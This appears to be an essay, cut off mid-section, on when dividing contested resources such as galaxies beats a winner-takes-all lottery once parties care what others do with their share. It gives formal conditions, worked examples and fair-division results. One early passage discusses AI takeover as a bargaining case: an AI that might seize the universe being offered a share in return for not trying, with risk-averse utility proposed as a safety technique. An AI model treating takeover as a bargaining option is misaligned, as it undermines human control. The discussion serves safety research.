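# When parties care how others use their share: why dividing resources can fail as a compromise

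## Splitting resources or drawing lots for them

Parties with different values often claim the same resources, as when heirs quarrel over an estate or states over a territory. Much of the recent discussion concerns a larger case, in which advanced AI makes the matter and energy of outer space usable and groups with rival ideas of a good future all want them. If the parties can't agree on one use for all the resources, there are two simple ways to settle who controls them. The parties can divide the resources and each use their own portion as they like, or they can draw lots and give everything to the winner. A short argument from the economics of risk favours dividing. The argument works if each party cares only about its own portion, but it can fail if a party also cares what the others do with theirs.

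### Why the split wins

A *split*, or partition, gives each party a fixed portion of the resources to use however it wants. A *winner-takes-all lottery* gives all the resources to one party chosen at random, with each party's chance of winning equal to its share in the split. For example, a party that would get 30 per cent in a split has a 30 per cent chance of getting everything in the lottery. On average it gets the same amount either way, and only the risk differs.

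A lottery can be a real alternative even if nobody draws lots. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, treats an all-out struggle for power as a lottery. He imagines two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a human's), with the winner imposing its values on everything within reach. If the two sides are equally strong, each has an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Real fights also cause destruction, so they are, if anything, worse than this lottery.

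How the split compares with the lottery depends on a party's *own-share utility*, the value it gets from the resources it controls itself. This utility is *concave* if each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before, *linear* if each adds the same, and *convex* if each adds more. Suppose two parties, A and B, have equal claims to a stock of size 1, and each gets a utility of √s, a convenient concave function, from a share of size s. Having everything is then worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0.

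Under the split, each party is certain to get half the stock, which has a utility of √0.5, or about 0.707. Under the lottery, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so both prefer the split. Each party would value a guaranteed quarter of the stock as much as the lottery, since √0.25 = 0.5. The parties could therefore throw away half the stock, split the rest equally, and be no worse off than under the lottery.

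Splitting also beats the lottery for every party when claims are unequal, and under any strictly concave own-share utility, not only the square root. Let u be such a utility, on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. A party with share s gets u(s) from the split and expects s × u(1) + (1 − s) × u(0) = s from the lottery. A strictly concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies above the straight line between those points, so u(s) is greater than s for every s between 0 and 1. With square roots, a party with a claim to a tenth gets 0.316 from the split and 0.1 from the lottery, while a party with a claim to nine tenths gains less from splitting, getting 0.949 instead of 0.9.

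In economists' terms, the split *Pareto dominates* the lottery *ex ante*, meaning that before the draw it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. This no longer holds after the draw, because the winner has something worth 1 and would have little reason to swap it for a share worth 0.707.

A party whose utility is linear in its own share is indifferent between getting half the resources for certain and having an even chance of getting them all. If getting everything is worth 1, both options are worth 0.5 to it. A party with convex utility prefers the lottery. Tomasik, for example, imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half the resources for certain are worth 0.25, while the lottery is still worth 0.5.

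### Compromise as insurance

People buy house insurance even though premiums exceed payouts on average, because losing a house hurts far more than paying premiums does. Tomasik explains the appeal of compromise the same way. A party whose utility is concave in resources is risk-averse about them, so a deal that removes the risk raises its expected utility even if it brings no extra resources. His most extreme case is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups. A tiny share of the cosmos would satisfy her, so her chance of getting what she wants through compromise is roughly the chance that the compromise goes through, which could be vastly higher than her chance of winning the whole cosmos.

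Tomasik adds that a split can beat a lottery for both sides even if only one is risk-averse. Insurance companies are roughly neutral about a gain or loss of a few million dollars, and they sell policies at a profit to people who aren't. If B's utility in the standard example becomes linear while A's remains a square root, an equal split leaves B as well off as the lottery does. But A prefers any share above a quarter to the lottery, so it can keep 40 per cent and offer B 60, with the extra tenth serving as a kind of insurance premium. A's utility is then √0.4, about 0.632, and B's is 0.6, compared with an expected 0.5 for each under the lottery.

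Tomasik credits the point about risk aversion to Carl Shulman, who had applied it to AI. In his conference abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claims that very different utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. An AI would therefore tend to accept a credible offer of cooperation from humans unless it thought it was very likely to win a conflict with them.

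According to *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, an AI that values resources linearly and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for not trying. A risk-averse AI would settle for much less. In one worked example, the AI's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which is close to its maximum at a few hundred dollars. Such an AI would give up an even chance of everything for a 51 per cent chance of about $394. Developers might aim for this curve in training, but Forethought offers no evidence that AIs will develop anything like it on their own. The case for training AIs this way is stronger if one doubts Shulman's claim that risk aversion arises by itself.

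*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether the future will go well, grants that self-interested wants are usually satisfied quickly, while altruistic ones are satisfied slowly or, if twice as many happy lives are twice as good, never. But the value of satisfying some self-interested wants may also keep growing in proportion to the resources spent on them. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want galaxies as collector's items. As people grow enormously rich, they satisfy the wants that can be satisfied and spend the rest on those that can't, so most resources end up going to the preferences with the slowest diminishing returns.

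This weakens the result more than Tomasik's treatment would suggest. He thinks agents with convex utility are rare, and perhaps they are, but their number isn't what matters if spending drifts toward preferences without diminishing returns. The damage is small for parties with linear utility. They lose nothing by splitting equally instead of drawing lots, and a concave party can offer them enough to make them prefer the split. Two linear parties can't make such a deal, so the case for dividing resources between them has to rest on something other than risk.

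### Dividing the galaxies

The argument matters for AI because it might call for a very large division, made early. Tomasik suggests that the reachable universe would be easiest to divide among factions before anyone sends the first self-replicating probes to settle it. Later, the factions would have to bargain across distances that light takes millions of years to cover, and they could not easily check whether the others had kept their word.

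Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes one such division. Suppose most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, on which a flourishing society in one galaxy achieves nearly all the value possible. A smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. The first group could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and the second could take all the other accessible galaxies, giving each a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. This is an extreme case of the bargain between a square-root A and a linear B. If the two groups drew lots at even odds instead, each could expect only about half of what it wants.

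*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, develops the same idea at length. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to weekend parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values concern things near Earth and in the near future, and human-scale amounts of resources satisfy them. Exotic values are better satisfied the more resources they get, regardless of where or when those resources are used. The cosmos could therefore be divided into shells around the Earth, with recognisable human life in the inner ones and increasingly strange projects further out. Exotic values would get 99 per cent of the cosmos, which would satisfy them 99 per cent as well as all of it. The remaining 1 per cent would satisfy mundane values about as well as the whole cosmos would.

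A footnote to the essay works this out as a bargaining problem. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and y the fraction of distant ones. The two utilities are

U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U(exotic) = x + 100y

If the parties split both kinds of resource in half, each gets 50.5. A lottery at even odds is also worth 50.5 to each, because the winner gets 101 and the loser gets nothing. If the party with mundane values takes everything nearby and the party with exotic values takes everything distant, each gets 100. Both functions are linear, so this gain comes from giving each party the kind of resource it wants most, not from insurance, and even parties that aren't risk-averse can benefit. But their preferences must differ. *Convergence and Compromise* is pessimistic about trade between two linear views that both want as much as possible of the same resources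 for different ends.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5 per cent, multiplying rough guesses at the probabilities of four premises. One premise, given a 45 per cent chance, is that mundane and exotic values will still favour different resources at the time of the division. The essay also argues that the arrangement is desirable because neither side has to make an unreasonable sacrifice, several methods of deciding under moral uncertainty lead to it, and no one would have anything to mourn.

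### What happens in the other portion

That last claim also depends on a premise not listed among the four, that no party cares what another does with its portion. The two formulas assume this because the utility of mundane values depends only on 1 − x and 1 − y, the portions they hold themselves, and not on what exotic values build with x and y. The square-root example assumes it too, since A gets 0.707 from its half whether B fills the other half with gardens or torture chambers.

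A *cross-share preference* is a preference about what another party does with its own share. It may be favourable or hostile, and a party can hold one even if the other's use of its share has no physical effect on it. For example, the common-sense group that has the Milky Way to itself might never receive a signal from the other galaxies and still be appalled to know what fills them.

Economists and computer scientists who study fair division usually assume that an agent's utility depends "solely on the items allocated to it", as Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*. They use a broader model in which each agent values every item separately for each possible recipient, so a student can gain when a roommate gets a piece of equipment and a firm can lose when a rival gets a patent. These *externalities* include cross-share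 preferences as well as more practical effects, such as the firm's lost profits.

In the standard model, indivisible items can always be allocated so that removing a single item would end any agent's envy of another. Connor and colleagues prove that this well-known guarantee can fail with externalities, and that the best general guarantee for n agents is then the removal of a number of items that grows in proportion to √n. Their theorem concerns envy over indivisible items, not risk over a divisible stock, so it does not refute the case for splitting. But it shows that results proved for parties who care only about their own portions may not hold when parties also care about others' portions.

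A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised the difficulty that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". The commenter gave the example of one person who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who sees life in a fully AI-managed environment as a kind of torture. The author replied that people who abhor suffering in nature usually care about its quantity, so they would care far more about the distant galaxies than about the Earth. The author had no good answer for someone whose only wish was that there be no suffering on Earth, but thought such values were rare.

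The reply has some force for an exotic party that objects to what happens in the small inner region, but it does not address the objection of someone with mundane values to what happens in the other 99 per cent. The claim about rarity is also based on the author's impression of what people value, not on a survey.

Tomasik's opening example has this structure. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want that suffering gone. If they cut the wilderness in two, the welfarists would have to live with the suffering in the ecologists' half. Tomasik instead describes a bargain over how to use the whole wilderness. The welfarists remove about 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, chosen from those the ecologists care about least, and each side ends up with a value of roughly 60 out of 100, compared with 50 from a fight.

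Under a plain split, a party with a hostile cross-share preference is certain to get half the resources, but the other half is certain to go to a use it detests. Under a lottery, there is an even chance that all of the resources go to that use and an even chance that none do. Concave own-share utility is a reason to prefer a certain half of what one values. It leaves open whether a certain half of what one hates is also better than a coin toss between all of it and none.

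## The exact condition under which a split still wins

Whether a certain half of something hateful is better than a coin toss between all of it and none depends on how fast the harm grows with the amount. Suppose A cares about B's portion as well as its own. Let x be A's share of the stock and y be B's, so that x + y = 1, and let A's utility be

U(A) = a(x) − h(y)

Here a is A's own-share utility, and h is A's *harm function*, which gives how bad B's share is for A at each size. Both functions are zero when the share is zero.

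A's claim is p, so it gets p for certain in the split and has a chance p of getting everything in the lottery. The split is worth

a(p) − h(1 − p)

to A. In the lottery, A either wins, which is worth a(1), or loses, which is worth −h(1) because B then has the whole stock. A's expected utility is

p·a(1) − (1 − p)·h(1)

A prefers the split if it is worth more than the lottery. With the own-share terms on one side and the harm on the other, the condition is

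a(p) − p·a(1) > h(1 − p) − (1 − p)·h(1)

The left side is the insurance gain that makes splitting attractive to a party that cares only about its own portion. With square-root utility and p = 1/2, it is 0.707 − 0.5, or 0.207. The right side is the harm A suffers from B's portion in the split, minus A's expected harm in the lottery. If this difference is positive, the split wins only when the insurance gain exceeds it, and if it is negative, A's objection is a further reason to split.

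The condition assumes that B would use a given amount of resources the same way however it got them. It doesn't depend much on the additive form of A's utility, which only keeps the two motives separate. For example, if A minded B's portion more when A was poor, one could still compare A's utility at the split with the weighted average of its utilities from having everything and having nothing.

### Shape and strength

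B's average share is 1 − p under both the split and the lottery. If a party's harm from B's share is linear, h(y) = ky, its expected harm depends only on that average. The expected harm is therefore k(1 − p) under both arrangements, so it gives the party no reason to prefer either one, and the right side of the condition is zero for every k.

If k = 10, A hates B's having the whole stock ten times as much as it would enjoy having the whole stock itself. With equal claims and square-root utility, the split gives A 0.707 − 5 = −4.293 and the lottery gives it 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. A would rather nobody had anything than accept either, but the split is still better than the lottery by 0.207, the same margin as if A had no objection to B's share.

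If harm is convex, each extra unit B receives does more harm than the one before. Giving B half the stock is then less than half as bad as giving B all of it. This makes A risk-averse about the harm and gives A a second reason to prefer the split.

Concave harm makes a split less attractive relative to a lottery. If the first unit does most of the damage, giving B a sure portion is nearly as bad for A as giving B everything, while a lottery offers a chance of avoiding the damage altogether. The extreme case is all-or-nothing harm, where any abhorrent use harms A by the same amount k, regardless of its size. The table compares four harm functions, assuming equal claims and square-root own-share utility.

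| Harm from a share y | Harm in the split | Average harm in the lottery | A's gain from splitting | The split loses for A if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k for any y above 0 | k | 0.5k | 0.207 − 0.5k | k is above 0.414 |
| k√y | 0.707k | 0.5k | 0.207 − 0.207k | k is above 1 |
| ky | 0.5k | 0.5k | 0.207 | never |
| ky² | 0.25k | 0.5k | 0.207 + 0.25k | never |

Strength matters only through shape. To see this in general, write h(y) = k·g(y), where g(1) = 1, so that k is the harm from B's having everything and g describes the shape. The right side of the condition becomes

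k × [g(1 − p) − (1 − p)]

Raising k increases the magnitude of this expression but can't change its sign. A stronger objection therefore makes the lottery more attractive if the harm is concave and the split more attractive if it is convex. Which moral views produce which shape is a separate question.

With all-or-nothing harm and square-root utility, the split loses for A once k exceeds 1/√p − 1, a threshold that falls as A's claim grows. It is 2.16 if A has a claim to a tenth of the stock, 0.414 for half, and 0.054 for nine tenths. A party with a nine-tenths claim gains little from the insurance a split provides, and by agreeing to it gives up a 90 per cent chance that the abhorrent use never happens. The strongest party can therefore be the hardest to persuade to split, even if its objection is fairly mild.

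### Does each party have to care mainly about its own portion?

A split can work even when a party cares more about the other's portion than its own. The party with k = 10 and linear harm, for example, cares far more about B's portion and still prefers the split.

It is usually sufficient, though, if "mainly" is strong enough. Suppose the harm never falls as B's share grows. Then B's portion in the split can't be worse for A than B's having everything, so the right side of the condition is at most p·h(1). It follows that A prefers the split, whatever the shape of the harm, if

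h(1) < a(p)/p − a(1)

With square-root utilities and equal claims, this means h(1) is below 0.414. If the worst B could do would harm A by less than about 41 per cent of what A would gain from having everything, the split wins whatever else is true of A's objection.

This breaks down if A's own-share utility is linear, because there is then no insurance gain to outweigh even a weak objection. If A suffers an all-or-nothing harm of 0.01, the split gives it 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 and the lottery gives it 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. So A can still prefer to draw lots even if it cares about its own share a hundred times as much as about B's. This matters because the parties who want very large resources may value them roughly linearly.

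The simple rule is exactly right when the claims are equal and the harm has the same concave shape as A's own-share utility, so that h(y) = k·a(y). The right side of the condition is then k times the left, so A prefers the split if and only if k is below 1. The square-root row of the table is one example.

### One objector or two

The split Pareto dominates the lottery ex ante only if the condition holds for both parties. If it fails, the result depends on whether one party objects or both do.

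Take all-or-nothing harm with k = 1, equal claims and square-root utility. Suppose first that the aversion is mutual, as it might be between two religious communities that each regard the other's rites as desecration. Each gets 0.707 − 1 = −0.293 from the split. In the lottery, each has an even chance of 1 or −1, which averages to 0. Both prefer the lottery, so it dominates the split, reversing the earlier result. They would even rather destroy the whole stock, which would give each of them 0 for certain, than divide it.

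Suppose that only A objects. A still gets −0.293 from the split and 0 from the lottery. B, which doesn't care what A does, gets 0.707 from the split and 0.5 from the lottery. A prefers the lottery and B prefers the split, so neither arrangement dominates the other. Giving A a bigger share doesn't help in this example, because A's payoff from a split, √x − 1, is negative unless A gets the whole stock. A might still accept a split if B agreed to use its share differently.

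| Who objects | A: split | A: lottery | B: split | B: lottery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 | The split dominates |
| Only A | −0.293 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 | Neither dominates |
| Both | −0.293 | 0 | −0.293 | 0 | The lottery dominates |

One-sided aversion is in a way a more awkward failure than mutual aversion, because parties who both object at least agree on what to do instead. With one objector, someone has to decide whether A's loss of 0.293 matters more than B's gain of 0.207, and the two figures are on separate scales. Each party's utility is set so that having everything is worth 1 to it, but having everything may not be equally good for both.

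### What the other party does first

So far we have assumed that B uses its whole portion in the way A hates, so the harm depends on the portion's size. But B will usually want many things, and where the abhorrent use ranks among them can matter as much as A's attitude.

Suppose B spends its first 0.2 on the abhorrent use and everything after that on things A doesn't mind. An equal split gives B 0.5, so the abhorrent use gets its full 0.2. In the lottery, it gets 0.2 if B wins and nothing if A wins, for an average of 0.1, which is half what it gets under the split.

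Suppose instead that B turns to the abhorrent use only after spending 0.6 on other things. With half the stock, B spends nothing on the abhorrent use. If B wins the whole stock in the lottery, it spends the remaining 0.4 on that use, so the lottery leads to an average of 0.2 being spent on it.

Suppose each unit of the abhorrent use harms A by c. If B funds that use first, A's expected harm is 0.2c under the split and 0.1c under the lottery, so A prefers the lottery once c exceeds about 2.07. If B funds it last, A's expected harm is zero under the split and 0.2c under the lottery, so A prefers the split for every c. A's moral view is the same in both cases, but B's priorities make the harm to A concave in B's share in the first case and convex in the second. If B spent a constant fifth of its share on the abhorrent use, the harm would be linear in that share.

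Even when A's objection is all-or-nothing, a split can still win if B gives low priority to the use A objects to. If B needs a share of 0.6 before starting that use, an equal split spares A the harm entirely, while the lottery leaves a 50 per cent chance of it. But if B's claim is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the split gives B enough to start. A then suffers the full k for certain and prefers the lottery once k exceeds 0.826.

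The prospects for a split therefore depend both on how much A hates something and on whether B would do it with the first resources it got or only after exhausting the uses it valued more. A split is much less promising if B regards cruelty as a sacred duty than if B regards it as a low-priority pastime, even if B would devote the same amount of resources to it in either case when given the whole cosmos.

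### Why bounded harm flattens out

Economists have long known that harmful externalities, such as pollution, tend to produce the awkward shape. The classic paper is Starrett's *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities* (1972). According to Murty's *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (2006), Starrett considered a firm whose maximum output falls as pollution rises but never drops below zero, because the firm can always shut down.

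Suppose a laundry earns 100 a day and loses money as smoke dirties its washing. At worst, the smoke puts it out of business, so the damage can't exceed 100. A convex damage curve never gets less steep, so once it starts rising it eventually passes any limit. The damage must therefore flatten out at some point, after which another chimney does little or no further harm.

Because of this, a market in rights to pollute has no price at which supply equals demand. As Murty explains, if polluters pay the laundry a positive price per unit of smoke, the laundry does best by closing and selling an unlimited number of rights. If the price is zero or negative, polluters want more rights than anyone will supply.

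The ceiling argument also applies to A's objection if A's disutility has a limit. Some decision theorists want all utilities to have limits, because without them some gambles have infinite value. Suppose the harm is K(1 − e^(−Y)), where Y is the amount B holds in some natural unit. If the whole stock is only 0.1 of a unit, the harm is close to linear, and half the stock does about 51 per cent of the harm of the whole. If the stock is 10 units, half of it does more than 99 per cent of the harm, so A objects to B holding half almost as much as to B holding all of it. An attitude that does not stop a split of a small stock from working can therefore make a split of a huge one fail.

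A's own-share utility may flatten out too, and this works in favour of splitting. If the stock is so large that any substantial share is almost as good, or almost as bad, as the whole, the condition approaches

(1 − p)·a(1) > p·h(1)

With equal claims, A then prefers the split if the benefit to A of having everything is greater than the harm to A of B having everything. If A has a claim to nine tenths, the harm must be less than a ninth of the benefit.

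There is some dispute over how widely Starrett's point applies. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, argue that the failure comes from the structure of the markets he used, not from externalities as such. According to Murty, they object that his model sets no reasonable limit on how many rights a victim can sell, whereas real land, air and water can absorb only so much waste. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* also argues that harmful externalities have no special connection with non-convexity. Murty partly agrees with both sides. The environment's capacity to absorb waste is a fixed resource and does not cause non-convexity, but firms can always add to the pollution itself, and the non-convexity remains there.

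A ceiling on A's harm shows only that the harm eventually flattens as B's share grows. It doesn't prove that the harm is concave over the relevant range, because B can hold at most the whole stock, which is finite and may be too small to reach the flat part.

Unlike a laundry, a moral objector also has no obvious way to shut down. Murty discusses a swimmer in a polluted river, adapting an example by Starrett and the economist Richard Zeckhauser. The swimmer can give up swimming and spend money on something else, so a limited amount of money can keep her as well off as before, however dirty the river gets. But Murty also gives a utility function in which pollution reduces the value of everything the consumer has. The compensation she needs then grows without limit as pollution rises, and her preferences remain convex. Someone appalled by suffering in another galaxy is arguably more like this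 consumer than like the swimmer, because there is no activity she can give up to escape it.

The whole comparison is limited because the economists' non-convexities concern trade-offs between goods when the outcome is certain, while the harm function in the condition has to measure A's attitude to gambles. In Murty's second example, the compensation rises faster and faster with pollution, but utility falls quickly at first and then flattens out. If that utility also described the consumer's attitude to risk, her harm would be the kind that favours a lottery. So we can use this literature's reasoning about ceilings here, but not its theorems.

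Even so, the comparison shows why a compromise can look right locally and still be a mistake. The standard remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the damage done by one more unit. Murty reports a result by the economists William Baumol and David Bradford that strong enough damage can make an economy's set of production possibilities non-convex. An economy with such a tax may then satisfy the usual first-order conditions for an optimum without being at even a local optimum, because those conditions require only that no small change improves matters to a first approximation.

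An equal split can have the same defect. Let both parties have square-root utility and a mutual harm of k√y. If x is A's share, the sum of their utilities is

(1 − k) × (√x + √(1 − x))

This sum is flat at x = 1/2 for every k. The equal split is the best division if k is below 1 and the worst if k is above 1. With k = 2, the sum is −1.414 at the equal split and −1 if either party has everything.

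### Spite and goodwill

Some parties object to a particular use of resources, while others resent a rival's doing well. In the second case, if A's harm is proportional to B's wellbeing, and B's wellbeing has diminishing returns to resources, then A's harm has diminishing returns too, because the first units B receives benefit B the most and so harm A the most.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) run into this problem in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, a theoretical study of markets in which people care about each other's consumption. They assume that each agent likes balanced bundles for itself, but not that it likes them for other people. They point out that a jealous agent could prefer a neighbour to have either of two bundles rather than a mixture of them, if the mixture would make the neighbour better off than either bundle alone.

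Dufwenberg and colleagues also describe a "Hateful Society" with two identical agents and one unit of each of two goods. Each agent's utility is its own wellbeing minus twice the other's, and wellbeing has diminishing returns in each good. They observe that leaving both goods unconsumed is Pareto efficient, since neither agent can be made better off without hurting the other. If the agents can't destroy the goods, the efficient divisions are those in which one agent holds all of at least one good. An even split of both goods isn't efficient, although it would be if each agent cared only about itself.

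Square roots make the example concrete. Suppose each agent's wellbeing is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts it has.

| Arrangement | Each agent's utility |
|---|---|
| Split both goods evenly | −1.414 |
| Draw lots for everything at even odds | −1 on average |
| One agent takes all of one good, the other all of the other | −1 |
| Destroy everything | 0 |

Giving each agent all of one good is as good as the lottery and involves no risk. It works because both get a lopsided bundle they don't much enjoy. Each agent loses some wellbeing, but gains more from seeing the other lose the same amount.

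Dufwenberg and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call social monotonicity, which requires that any increase in resources can be shared out so as to make everyone better off. In a society of two where each agent subtracts k times the other's wellbeing from its own, the condition holds only if k is below 1. Otherwise, however the increase is shared, the other's gain bothers at least one agent at least as much as its own gain pleases it. An equal split starts to lose to the lottery at the same threshold when harm and own-share utility have the same shape. If social monotonicity holds, every efficient allocation is also efficient when judged only by each agent's own wellbeing, and a market can reach it after a suitable redistribution.

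Call an agent's preferences *separable* if its ranking of bundles for itself doesn't depend on what others have. A's utility, a(x) − h(y), is separable because B's portion makes A worse off without changing what A wants to do with its own. Dufwenberg and colleagues also prove that agents with separable preferences who take market prices as given buy and sell exactly as if they were selfish. So parties who trade as if they were selfish may still care what happens in the other portion. Ordinary trade after a split won't reliably fix the harm either, because a market equilibrium need not be efficient when agents have such concerns.

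Goodwill has the opposite effects from aversion. If A is glad of B's share, with diminishing returns, a split's advantage over the lottery is larger for A than if A were indifferent. Suppose A gains 0.5√y from B's share y. The split is then worth 0.707 + 0.354 = 1.061 to A and the lottery is worth 0.75, so A's advantage from splitting grows from 0.207 to 0.311. Linear goodwill cancels out, just as linear aversion does. Only convex goodwill weakens the case for splitting, as when A admires a huge project of B's that is worthless unless B has nearly all the resources.

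Friendly parties can still end up with a poor division if each acts alone. In another example by Dufwenberg and colleagues, Agents 1 and 3 have one unit each of a single good and Agent 2 has none. Agent 2 is selfish. Agents 1 and 3 care about each other's consumption and two thirds as much about Agent 2's, but not about their own. Neither will give anything to Agent 2, because each would rather give a unit to the other. Agents 1 and 3 therefore end up with a utility of 1 each, although they would each have 4/3 if both gave everything to Agent 2.

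### A stock that isn't the same everywhere

The derivation assumes a uniform stock, but a party may object strongly to what happens near its home and hardly at all to the same thing far away. Researchers who study the fair division of non-uniform stocks usually assume *additive* values, meaning that the value of a whole allocation is the sum of the values of its parts. For a uniform stock, additivity means that own-share utility and harm are both linear.

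*Externalities in Cake Cutting*, by Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang, represents a divisible resource as a cake. Each agent values every part of the cake separately for each possible recipient. The paper uses an older mathematical result to show that n agents can cut the cake into n pieces that everyone regards as equal, with at most (n − 1)n² cuts. For every agent i and every recipient j, giving j any one piece is worth exactly 1/n as much to i as giving j the whole cake.

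If each agent takes one of these pieces, agent i's total value is the average of the values it places on each agent, itself included, having the whole cake. An equal-chance lottery gives agent i the same value on average, so giving everyone an equal slice of every region matches the lottery without the risk. This agrees with the linear row of the table, apart from the insurance gain, which additive parties don't have.

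Brânzei and colleagues assume that no agent assigns a negative value to anything, so their model doesn't directly cover aversion. But one can extend this result by applying the same cutting theorem separately to what each agent likes and what it hates, so that every piece contains an equal share of each.

Both parties can now do better because their tastes differ. Suppose the two regions are North and South. A values holding each at 4, but loses 6 if B holds the North and only 2 if B holds the South. B values the North at 3 and the South at 5 and doesn't care what A does. An even lottery for both regions, or an equal share of each, gives A 0 and B 4. If A takes the North and B takes the South, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 and B gets 5. Both gain, even though neither is risk-averse and A's objections are as strong as before.

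A region matters to A according to A's *stake* in it, which is how much more A values holding the region than having B hold it. A's stake is 10 in the North and 6 in the South. Connor and colleagues use the same subtraction in their proofs, giving each agent a separate set of stakes against every other agent. With only two parties, each has one set of stakes, so a hostile preference simply makes a region more important to win, and familiar methods of division still work.

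For example, A can cut the stock into two parts so that it doesn't mind which one it gets, taking into account what B will do with the other. B then chooses, and neither party wants to swap. For two parties with additive values, not wanting to swap guarantees each at least the value of an even lottery for everything. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) proves this for indivisible items with both positive and negative externalities. If a party's actual outcome is at least as good for it as the swapped one, it is at least as good as the average of the two. That average is half the sum of the party's values for every item in either party's hands, which is also the value of the lottery.

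With three parties, the absence of envy no longer guarantees this. Aziz and colleagues give an example with one item, where Agent 1 gains 1 if Agent 2 gets it and no other outcome matters to anyone. If Agent 3 gets the item, nobody envies anybody, since Agent 1 wouldn't benefit from taking it. But Agent 1 gets 0, while a lottery with equal chances would give it 1/3 on average. If we subtract 1 from all of Agent 1's values, the example becomes one of aversion, where Agent 1 loses 1 unless Agent 2 gets the item. In both versions Agent 1 would like Agents 2 and 3 to swap, but ordinary envy only covers swaps that involve Agent 1 itself.

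Brânzei and colleagues therefore define a stricter test, under which an allocation is *swap stable* if no agent would benefit from any two agents swapping shares, including two others. Their proof that every swap-stable division of the whole cake gives each agent a fair share contains a stronger result. Adding up the no-swap conditions for every pair shows that each agent values the division at least as much as the average of its values for each agent having everything, which is again the value of the lottery. This step doesn't require the values to be positive, so it also holds for parties who hate each other's uses.

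A split can do worse than a lottery when the resources are indivisible. Aziz and colleagues describe two agents and three items, where each agent gains nothing from owning an item and loses 100 for each item the other owns. One agent must end up with at most one item, and so loses at least 200. An even lottery for all three items would give each agent an average loss of 150. No division matches the lottery for both agents, solely because they can't cut the third item in half.

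Aziz and colleagues propose a standard that agents can't always meet but can always come close to. With n agents, an agent's *general fair share* is the value it would expect if each item had one chance in n of going to the recipient it likes best and otherwise went to the one it likes least. For two agents, this equals the value of the lottery, so no division of the three items in the example meets it for both. For more than two, it is usually lower, because every unfavourable draw counts as the worst one. A simple procedure gets every agent to within one item of this standard. The agents take turns choosing the item whose best and worst outcomes differ most for that agent and deciding who gets it. An agent can therefore use its turn to keep an item away from another agent it fears, without taking it for itself.

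Connor and colleagues, whose bound on envy grows with √n, show that even very limited interest in others' portions causes the difficulty. Their bound applies even if everyone cares only about their own items and what one particular agent receives. They also describe a randomised method that makes the bundles so similar that one can hand them out in any order and keep the same guarantee. This is the nearest equivalent, for indivisible items, of giving everyone an equal slice of every region. The method's guarantee is weaker, because the number of items one may have to remove to end envy grows in proportion to n, but no agent can improve its expected result by lying about its values, including its values for what others receive.

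This property is useful because the parties' objections are hard to observe from outside. Asking the parties may not be enough, even if they answer honestly. Brânzei and colleagues prove that no finite series of questions is sure to find a fair division of the cake between two agents if each question concerns an agent's value for a piece in one particular recipient's hands. Without externalities, a single question is enough for one agent to cut the cake into halves of equal value. With externalities, the right place to cut depends on the balance between what the agent wants for itself and what it wants for the other, and each question reveals only one of these.

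## Uses of a share that other parties abhor

An *abhorrent use* is a use of party B's share that party A strongly disvalues, even though it takes nothing from A's share. Most of the examples people discuss involve suffering, which B may want as a goal or cause as a side effect of pursuing something else. B will usually demand less in return for avoiding the suffering if it is a side effect. The amount of suffering may also grow differently with B's share in the two cases.

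### Suffering as a side effect

Tomasik imagines a robotics company that trains its robots by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties. The company's algorithm works extremely well but makes the robots suffer, so robot welfarists campaign for a ban. The company does nothing to the welfarists or their property, and they object only for the robots' sake. The two sides eventually agree to let the company use the algorithm if it shows an ethics committee a clear need. This prevents much of the suffering and preserves the most important uses.

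The dispute Tomasik describes between deep ecologists and animal welfarists can take the same form. He suggests that some ecologists would accept lifelike robot animals that stop feeling anything while a predator eats them, or a simulation of the wild Earth that leaves out the painful computations. Others might refuse these substitutes if they agree with Ned Hettinger, whom Tomasik quotes, that respecting nature includes respecting the painful killings that support life.

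A blog essay, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that good enough technology would mostly eliminate suffering that is a side effect of pursuing other goals. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had reflected as much as they liked. According to the essay, the ideal cow for meat production is a pile of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing, and the ideal algorithm for any other purpose would also have no capacity for suffering. If the best design did involve suffering, an owner who cared about it even slightly would choose a different one.

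This may be too optimistic. The essay acknowledges that suffering probably evolved because it was useful, and Tomasik's company uses its algorithm because it trains robots so well. An owner who cares only a little will switch to a painless method only if they lose little by switching. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatical movements could shape the far future, raises the possibility of a regime gaining large economic benefits by exploiting digital minds in ways that cause extreme suffering.

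### Suffering as the purpose

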